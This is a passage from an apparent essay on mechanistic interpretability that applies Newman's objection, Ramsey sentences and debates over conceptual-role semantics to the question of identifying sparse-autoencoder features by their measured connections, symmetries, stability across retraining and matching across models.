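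Newman had considered a version of this reply. He objected that Russell would have to compare the importance of relations while knowing only which objects they connect. "Importance" would then be a basic quality that nobody could explain, which Newman found absurd. Carnap had accepted much the same consequence when he proposed that "founded", his term for natural relations, might be a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman.

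*Ramsey equivalence* argues that even restricting the relations wouldn't make the Ramsey sentence an adequate account of structure. If the sentence did capture a theory's structure, two theories would have the same structure whenever their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Under one restriction, this test is too strict, because it counts theories as different even when each can define the other's terms. A looser restriction may allow all the relations again, and even if it doesn't, the test counts too many theories as the same.

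Melia and Saatsi, whose argument *Ramsey equivalence* also discusses, would keep some relations fixed instead. A term such as "has mass" applies to both observable and unobservable things, so we can understand it before we know anything about particles. Ketland's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it replaces these mixed terms with variables too. Russell gave a similar reply in his letter. *Ramsey equivalence* objects that Newman's argument still applies to any theoretical terms that the fixed terms don't define.

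In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) proposes a different reading of Russell. On this reading, we know one definite structure, including how its objects are related, but not which objects they are. That is far more than knowing that some relations exist, so it isn't trivial, and Newman's objection then only restates what structural realists already believe. But to know that the suitcases have a particular order, rather than that some order exists, one has to have a particular relation in mind, such as "heavier than", which the structure alone doesn't supply.

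Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman give up the spirit of structural realism. That may be a problem for philosophers who want to show that our knowledge is purely structural. Someone interpreting a network doesn't need to show this, so they can use whatever they know about the network.

### Why measured weights help

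An interpreter can measure the relations in a network, so "excites with weight 2" has a fixed meaning and only the features are unknown. Newman's argument depends on choosing the relations freely, which isn't possible here.

In the one-feature version of the toy network, the feature $k = \max(0,\,2A+2B-3)$ raises the logit of C whenever A and B occur together. Suppose we add two features, $m$ and $n$, that have no connections. If "excites" and "strength" could mean anything, we could say that A "excites" $m$ and B "excites" $n$, and assign $m$ and $n$ whatever "strengths" the formula requires. The Ramsey sentence for $f$, $g$ and $h$ would then be true of this network. If the terms refer to measured weights, the sentence is false because the weight from A to $m$ is zero.

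Putnam thought that any restriction on what words refer to would be just another sentence of the theory, which we could also interpret so that it comes out true. Lewis replied that the interpretation has to conform to the restriction itself, not merely make a sentence about it true. Similarly, writing "these arrows are causal" into a feature's description doesn't help if "causal" can also mean anything, so the interpreter has to look up the weights or run the ablations.

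Once the weights are fixed, checking for a second fit is a finite search. A dictionary of 30 million features has about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ ordered triples, but the anchors rule out almost all of them. Suppose 40 features receive a weight within 5% of 2 from token A, and another 40 receive one from token B, which leaves 1,600 pairs. For each pair, the interpreter looks for a later feature that takes input from both with weights near 1 and has a threshold near 3. If only one triple passes, the description is unique in that dictionary.

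### Features that can trade places

Even with every weight fixed, two features can have exactly the same position in the network. In the toy network, $f$ and $g$ are interchangeable unless the description names a token. To see this, swap A with B and $f$ with $g$:

| Connection | Weight | Connection after the swap | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to $f$ | 2 | B to $g$ | 2 |
| A to $g$ | 0 | B to $f$ | 0 |
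| $f$ to $h$ | 1 | $g$ to $h$ | 1 |
| $h$ to C | positive | $h$ to C | positive |

A relabeling that leaves a graph unchanged in this way is an *automorphism*. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from node $i$ to node $j$, and $\pi$ is the relabeling, then

$$W_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)} = W_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The relabeling must also map each feature to one with the same threshold. If it does, any description that uses only weights and thresholds and is true of $(f, g, h)$ is also true of $(g, f, h)$. The proof resembles Newman's, except that the relabeling has to map the measured weights onto themselves instead of onto relations we invent.

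Conversely, if a description includes every weight and threshold in the graph and requires the features to be distinct, its only other realizers come from automorphisms. So relations can single out a feature exactly when no automorphism moves it while leaving the named tokens in place. Leitgeb and Ladyman, whose work Frigg and Votsis mention, use unlabeled graphs to make the related philosophical point that two distinct objects can be alike in every respect.

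Naming A alone is enough to separate $f$ from $g$. A excites only $f$, so $g$ must be the other feature that feeds $h$. One name can also resolve a larger symmetry. Suppose a model has seven features, each of which fires on the name of one day and promotes the name of the next. If the names are hidden, we can rotate the week by any number of days without changing the graph, so there are seven ways to match the features to days. Once we know which feature fires on "Monday", we can work out the other six from the graph.

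In a larger graph, an interpreter can find such swaps with a version of the Weisfeiler–Lehman method:

1. Give each named token its own label. Give all unnamed tokens one label per type (input or output), and give features with the same threshold a shared label.
2. For each node, list its incoming and outgoing weights along with the label of the node at the other end. Ignore the order of the list.
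3. If two nodes share a label but have different lists, give them different labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop splitting. Any feature with a label to itself is unique.
5. For two features that still share a label, make two copies of the graph. Mark one feature in the first copy and the other feature in the second with the same new label, then repeat the process on both copies. If the copies end up with different labels, no automorphism swaps these features.
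6. If the labels still match, keep marking pairs of nodes, one in each copy, until every label is unique. Then check all the weights. If they don't match, go back and try other pairs.

Without named tokens, the method separates $h$ from $f$ and $g$ in the first round because $h$ has different connections. The tokens A and B still share a label, and so do $f$ and $g$. If we name A, then $f$ and $g$ have different lists and so get different labels.

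Steps 5 and 6 are necessary because features can share a label without being interchangeable. Suppose every feature in one layer excites two features in the next, every later feature takes input from two earlier ones, and all the weights are equal. In one part of the network, two earlier features excite the same two later ones. In another part, four earlier and four later features form a ring in which neighboring earlier features share only one target. Every earlier feature has the same list, so they all keep the same label, but no automorphism maps a feature in the pair to one in the ring.

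Exact symmetry is probably rare in a trained network, since two weights seldom agree to many decimal places. But a description that relies on tiny differences, such as "the feature with a weight of 2.000413 from 'Hong'", may pick out one feature without explaining how it differs from its neighbors. It is better to look for swaps that change no weight by more than the description's tolerance. The interpreter can look for them by rounding the weights before running the method, then checking any swaps against the original values. Rounding can separate weights as close as 1.99 and 2.01, so the interpreter should also compare the feature directly with those most similar to it.

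### Choosing the features to fit the description

The weights depend on the features, which depend on how researchers trained the dictionary. Suppose $f$ and $g$ come from a small dictionary. A larger one could add a feature $u$ for A and B together, because the training penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Then $f$ and $g$ could be inactive whenever $h$ fires, and $h$ would get all its input from $u$. The claim "$f$ and $g$ together make $h$ fire" would be true with the small dictionary and false with the large one, even though the model is the same.

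*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new variables, and assign some of these variables to each step of the algorithm. This choice can give them far more freedom in matching the network to the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the variables for one step from one run into the other, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of outputs that match.

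Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

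Roughly, because each activation identifies the input, a complex enough map can recover the input and output whatever values the algorithm would have computed. When researchers change one of those values, the map can convert the changed set of values into an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The last condition plays a similar role to the size requirement in Newman's argument.

The experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Only the two largest models learned the task. With a complex map, the proposed algorithm still aligned perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. With a linear map, alignment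 with the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed that model's progress at the task during training.

However, the complex map had low accuracy when the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences. This suggests that the map had memorized facts about particular names rather than found a variable that the model uses for names in general.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and compare it to earlier arguments by Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. In their view, even a strange map gives researchers a way to control the network in principle, so they are willing to call the result an implementation. But an implementation can be a poor explanation. A good explanation should also predict behavior on inputs that researchers haven't tried, which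 is unlikely if the map's variables have little to do with how the network works.

Geiger and colleagues describe a case where a simple map was enough. A network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects within each pair were either the same in both pairs or different in both. Researchers couldn't find the steps of the expected algorithm in separate groups of neurons, but they found them after rotating the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on altered versions of a task.

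*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three other safeguards: requiring each variable to use a separate part of the network, penalizing maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. These make contrived maps less likely to pass but don't rule them out.

Dictionary features are much more restricted than the variables in Sutter and colleagues' proof. A typical feature reads along one direction, applies a threshold and writes along one direction, so it can't look up an arbitrary fact about each input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a dictionary could fit any description. But Sutter and colleagues had no general argument for preferring linear maps, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. So the interpreter should decide which kinds of features to allow before looking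 for a fit, and then test the description on new inputs.

### Several circuits for one behavior

A network can also have many explanations when its parts and weights are fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logic problems, keeping them small enough to list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways. Starting instead from two algorithms for XOR, they found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

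The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic problems at once reduced the number, but only up to about four problems. Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one interpretation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that large models can also have several accurate circuits with little overlap. Suppose four connections contribute 3, 1, 2 and 2 to an answer, and the model gives that answer if the total exceeds 3.5. The connections worth 3 and 1 are enough together, and so are the two worth 2. As the number of connections grows, so does the number of different sets that are each enough.

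These results weaken the claim that a circuit is *the* explanation of a behavior more than they weaken a description of one feature. In the example with four connections, all four exist and have definite sizes, so an interpreter can include them all instead of choosing a pair. Also, much of the variety that Méloux and colleagues found comes from deciding which activations count as "true" and which as "false". The description $h = \max(0, f+g-3)$ doesn't depend on whether we call $h$ an AND gate.

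An interpreter who keeps a description short may list only the neighbors in one sufficient circuit. Another interpreter could describe the same feature by its neighbors in a different circuit, and the two descriptions might seem to conflict. Each description could also fit other features that the omitted connections would rule out.

Another reply is that different circuits may carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies how circuit claims vary with researchers' choices, calls this the strongest objection to its own study and cites evidence for it from Bayat Makou and colleagues. If the objection is right, the choice of circuit matters less for explaining the behavior. It still matters for identifying a feature, because a description of what the circuits have in common would fit the matching part of each one.

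If features are reused across tasks, connections that matter on a second task can rule out candidates that fit equally well on the first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such reuse for attention heads, with circuits for two unrelated language tasks in GPT-2 Medium sharing about 78% of their most important heads.

### What has to be fixed before the search

A relational description is checkable only if the interpreter can't adjust it to fit whatever the search finds. Six things have to be settled in advance:

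| What to fix | What could go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| The dictionary and the kind of features it may contain | Someone could construct features that fit |
| The meaning and scale of each connection | Some relation with the right pattern always exists |
| Enough named tokens to break the symmetries | Features could trade places |
| The tolerances | They could widen until something fits |
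| The set of candidate features | A second fit could lie just outside the search |
| The corpus or prompts, for any relation that depends on them | A connection could be strong in one text and absent in another |

The search can end in one of three ways. If nothing fits, the description is false of that dictionary. If exactly one set of features fits, the description has identified them, and the interpreter can test whether it also predicts what they do on new inputs. If several sets fit, the interpreter should check whether they differ only by a symmetry. If so, adding more connections between unnamed features won't help, and the description needs another token. If not, at least one weight or threshold differs between the sets by more than the tolerance, and adding it to the description will separate them.

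## Recognizing the same role in another dictionary or model

A description that fits exactly one set of features in a dictionary may not fit anything in another. If researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point, every feature gets a new number, some of its neighbors disappear, and the weights to the others change. A larger dictionary also splits some neighbors into several features. Suppose an interpreter has described a feature by twenty neighbors and, after retraining, finds a feature with nine of them. Anyone using the old feature to monitor the model needs to know whether the new feature is the same one.

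### The holism objection

Inferential-role semantics, which identifies a word's meaning with its role in reasoning, faces the same problem when comparing people. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore argue that once any part of a word's role counts toward its meaning, it is hard to avoid counting all of it. The *holism* objection is that two people whose beliefs differ at all would then differ in the content of every belief, so no two people would ever share a belief, no translation would be correct, and nobody could change their mind.

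Two training runs never produce exactly the same weights. If every connection helps to make a feature what it is, no feature ever recurs.

One reply is that only some connections count. For words, these are usually taken to be *analytic* inferences, which hold because of meaning alone, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal". Fodor and Lepore explain why a role theorist needs such a limit. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine. But someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous even though very few cows, and very few brown things, are. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would then be part of the phrase's role without coming from the role of either word. Counting only analytic inferences would exclude it, but doing so requires a principled line between what "cow" means and what people believe about cows. Fodor and Lepore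 say that most philosophers doubt such a line exists.

This argument is less of a problem for features. An interpreter can measure a "brown cow" feature's connection to "dangerous" directly, so the feature's description doesn't have to follow from those of "brown" and "cow" features. Which connections count as essential can also depend on the interpreter's purpose. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6 + 9 feature, an interpreter could require input from features for the two digits and output to features for sums ending in 5, and let everything else vary. As with tolerances, they have to choose these requirements before they search.

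Another reply is that two roles only have to be similar. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) object that similarity can't replace sameness. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if "dead" covered both, some false sentences would be counted as true. A landscape with a tiger can look much like one without, but the difference matters a great deal. Likewise, the two "green" features look alike, but only one affected the model's answer about grass.

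A chain of matches can also connect two dissimilar features. Suppose two features match if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors is at least 0.7, and three successive dictionaries contain features whose decoder vectors point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees in the same plane. Each feature matches the one before it, with a cosine of 0.77, but the last has a cosine of only 0.17 with the first. An interpreter tracking a feature through several rounds of retraining should therefore compare each version with the original.

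Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, try to answer another of Fodor's objections. Suppose we measure how similar two people's concepts of George Washington are by counting the beliefs about him that they share. To count them, we must already know which of their beliefs are the same. Counting shared neighbors in two dictionaries is circular in the same way, because we have to match the neighbors first.

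A Ramsey sentence avoids part of this circularity because it uses variables instead of naming the neighboring features, so it can be true of both dictionaries even if their features are numbered differently.

### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed comparing concepts by their positions in a space, a view known as *state-space semantics*. In his example, each face is a point, each dimension measures some property of faces, and faces that look alike lie close together.

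Fodor and Lepore reply that positions in the space mean nothing until someone says what its dimensions stand for. If one dimension measured the weight of a face's owner instead of the width of the nose, faces at nearby points would no longer look alike. The dimensions can't get their meaning from positions in the same space, and if they got it from positions in a second space, that space's dimensions would need meanings too. If causal links to the world give the dimensions their meaning, such links might do the same for every concept, making the space unnecessary.

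Comparing two people is even harder, because their spaces may have different dimensions. Suppose you and I both classify rocks by hardness, color and weight, and we agree on all three. You also classify things by how animate they are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts of rocks match on every dimension we share, but it would be odd to call the concepts similar.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, propose ignoring the dimensions and comparing distances. Suppose one network represents three colors by points that are 3, 4 and 5 units apart, and a network with more neurons represents them by points 6, 8 and 10 units apart. The two triangles have the same shape, even if no neuron in one network corresponds to a neuron in the other. To measure this similarity, they list the distances between all pairs of points in each network and calculate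 the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 in this example. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or enlarging one of the spaces doesn't change the correlation.

The researchers trained small networks to sort color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four forms. Three forms encoded measurements of the light, and the fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by color. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same form, and above 0.8 between networks that used different encodings of the light. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 neurons in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.93 if they used the same form. But the correlation between networks trained on light measurements and networks trained on list numbers was only about 0.3. The researchers attribute this low correlation mostly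 to shorter training.

The high correlations show that networks of different sizes can arrange the same colors in nearly the same way, though all the networks had learned the same five labels, which encouraged them to group the colors alike. The correlations don't show that anyone could find the matching points from the distances alone, because Laakso and Cottrell already knew which color sample had produced each point. Zinszer et al. (2016) make this criticism of *representational similarity analysis*, a related neuroscience method that scores how well two sets of similarities agree overall but doesn't pair the items.

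Churchland called the result "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. Fodor and Lepore replied that the dimensions of these spaces are neurons, not properties such as hardness, so two spaces can match without matching in meaning. They may not even match in function. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain makes an animal flee. If the same neurons, connected to each other in the same way, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might have some other effect or none.

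This reply is persuasive against a theory of meaning. It is a weaker objection to using distances only to find candidates and then checking what each one does. The check is necessary, since Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers using representational similarity analysis may have reached contradictory findings because they drew incorrect conclusions about mechanism.

### How many features survive retraining

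Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model share a coordinate system, so researchers can compare their features' vectors directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

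Only 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many unshared features still had good descriptions, so an interpretable feature may well be missing from another dictionary.

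In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder vectors to match.

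Removing the recurring, or stable, features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Stability also distinguished trained from random models. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions could still score well.

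Many unstable features seem to be different ways of dividing up the same region, just as we can describe any location on a flat map by its distances north and east or equally well by its distances northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run also covered much the same region as those of another. An interpreter who can't find such a feature again may still be able to find the group it belonged to.

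The training method can change these figures considerably. An older kind of SAE, which penalizes total strength instead of fixing how many features may fire, gave 81% stable features on the same GPT-2 layer but reconstructed the activations less accurately. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could fire at once, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The paper also gives a way to predict from a single run which features will recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a classifier using six statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each fires. An interpreter could use this classifier to choose neighbors that are likely to reappear after retraining.

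High agreement between runs can be misleading. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines a type of SAE whose runs started from the same decoder vectors, so their final agreement couldn't show that training had made them converge. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even when decoder vectors agree, how strongly the features activate on a given input often differs, so it helps to check that a recurring feature also fires on the same text.

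Newer training methods improve agreement between dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector by requiring their dot product to be 1. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) finds the best feature strengths for each activation separately before every update to the dictionary.

Features can also be hard to match between a smaller dictionary and a larger one. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) looked for each feature of a smaller dictionary in larger ones. The best matches had an average cosine of about 0.90, but the share of features recovered fell to 55–65% under a strict test.

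As a rough estimate, if a description lists twenty neighbors and each has a 42% chance of recurring in the next dictionary, independently of the others, about eight will recur. Finding nine of the twenty is therefore about what we should expect if the feature is the same. The chance that all twenty recur is about 3 in 100 million, so a description that requires every neighbor will almost certainly fail. The chance that at least five recur is about 97%, so a description that requires any five can still work if five are enough to exclude similar features. The input and output tokens don't change when researchers retrain a dictionary, so connections to them are the easiest to check again.

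### Matching two systems from their relations alone

Two models have no common coordinate system, so a cosine between their vectors is meaningless. The simplest solution is to run both models on the same text and pair the features that fire in the same places. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues did this with SAEs for several language models and found that the paired features were arranged in significantly similar ways. The pairs came from shared inputs, as in the color experiment.

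Goldstone and Rogosky tested whether relations can also identify which items match. Their program, ABSURDIST, receives only the distances between items within each of two systems. It gives every possible pair of items, one from each system, a score that starts near 0.5. The score rises if the two items are at similar distances from other items that already seem to match, and falls if either item matches a different item strongly. The program repeats these updates thousands of times, so all the matches develop together. This is their answer to Fodor's circle, since no match has to be settled first.

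In one experiment, a program had to match random points on a plane to a copy in which each point had been shifted slightly at random. With shifts of 0.3%, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half of trials with 3 points, 74% with 5 and 92% with 15. More points make more mistakes possible, but they also give each point a more distinctive set of distances to the others. When the shifts doubled to 0.6%, the program matched all 15 points in only 17% of trials. That is still far better than chance (less than one in a trillion), but it shows that the method tolerates little noise. The program usually found either all the matches or none.

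These systems were copies of each other by design. Brett Roads and Bradley Love looked for the same effect in real data in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2020), comparing how concepts relate to each other in text with how they relate in images. Matchings with more correct pairs tended to preserve the similarities between concepts better, so the relations contain information about which concept is which. They also found that matching gets easier with more concepts.

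In a harder test, Alexis Conneau and colleagues matched word vectors from two languages in 2018 without a bilingual dictionary. They trained a rotation of one language's vectors until a second network could no longer distinguish them from the other language's vectors, then refined the rotation. The top translation was correct for about 82% of test words from English to Spanish, but only about a third from English to Chinese.

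Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar for text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without examples of the same passage embedded by both. Training rewards translations that look like real vectors of the second model, return to where they started when translated back, and keep the relations the original vectors had to each other. When the researchers left out either of the last two requirements, accuracy fell to zero.

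To test a translation, they checked whether the nearest of thousands of candidate vectors came from the same passage. Some of the models were so closely related that this worked without any translation, so the informative results come from models built on different base networks:

| What the researchers translated | Candidates | Correct passage ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text like the training data | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
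| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Training-like text, into CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 35% |
| Training-like text, out of CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

The first row is impressive because comparing the vectors directly gave 0%, as did standard matching methods, even though they were given the candidates. The later rows show that the translation depends on familiar material and on similar models, and CLIP is less similar because it also learned from images. The translation also depends on the amount of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million vectors from the first model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best run.

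The experiments without paired data still had some outside information, since both sets of passages were in English and came from the same collection, so the two models had similar things to represent. None of these experiments matched SAE features by what excites them and what they excite. Features would be harder to match in one respect, because a large share of them may have no partner, whereas every passage has a correct translation.

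### How much a few anchors add

Goldstone and Rogosky measured the effect of a single anchor by telling ABSURDIST one correct pair at the start. With 15 points and shifts of 0.6%, it matched 31% of the points correctly without help. If the hint had fixed only its own pair, accuracy would have risen to

$$\frac{0.31 \times 14 + 1}{15} \approx 35.6\%.$$

The actual increase was much larger, because the known pair helped match its neighbors, which then helped match theirs. The benefit generally grew with the number of points. In another test, the program did best when it used both the distances within each system and outside information about which items were alike, even though the total weight on evidence stayed the same.

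Anchors can also make a method work where it would otherwise fail. Anders Søgaard and colleagues found in 2018 that translation without a dictionary failed almost completely between English and Finnish, Estonian or Greek. When they started from words spelled the same in both languages, such as names and numbers, accuracy rose to roughly 30–40%.

We can estimate from geometry how many anchors are enough. The flat map of cities needed three known locations, and a space with $d$ dimensions needs $d + 1$. Most of the embedding models that Jha and colleagues used have 768 dimensions. If two such models differed only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection, 769 paired passages could fix the translation exactly. By comparison, vec2vec used a million unpaired passages from each model. Real models differ in other ways, so they would need more than 769 pairs, but probably far fewer than a million.

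Different dictionaries and models share many reference points for matching features. Two dictionaries for the same model share its whole vocabulary, and models with different tokenizers can still process the same text. An interpreter can start from the tokens and match features layer by layer. A mistake in an early layer could cause errors in every later one, so the interpreter should also check at each layer that matched features fire on the same passages.

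Even a good match doesn't answer Fodor and Lepore's point about the larger brain, so the interpreter should also test what the candidate feature does. For a 6 + 9 feature, the interpreter would compare the candidate on 36 + 59 and 36 + 58, then repeat the experiment that reversed the original feature's activity.
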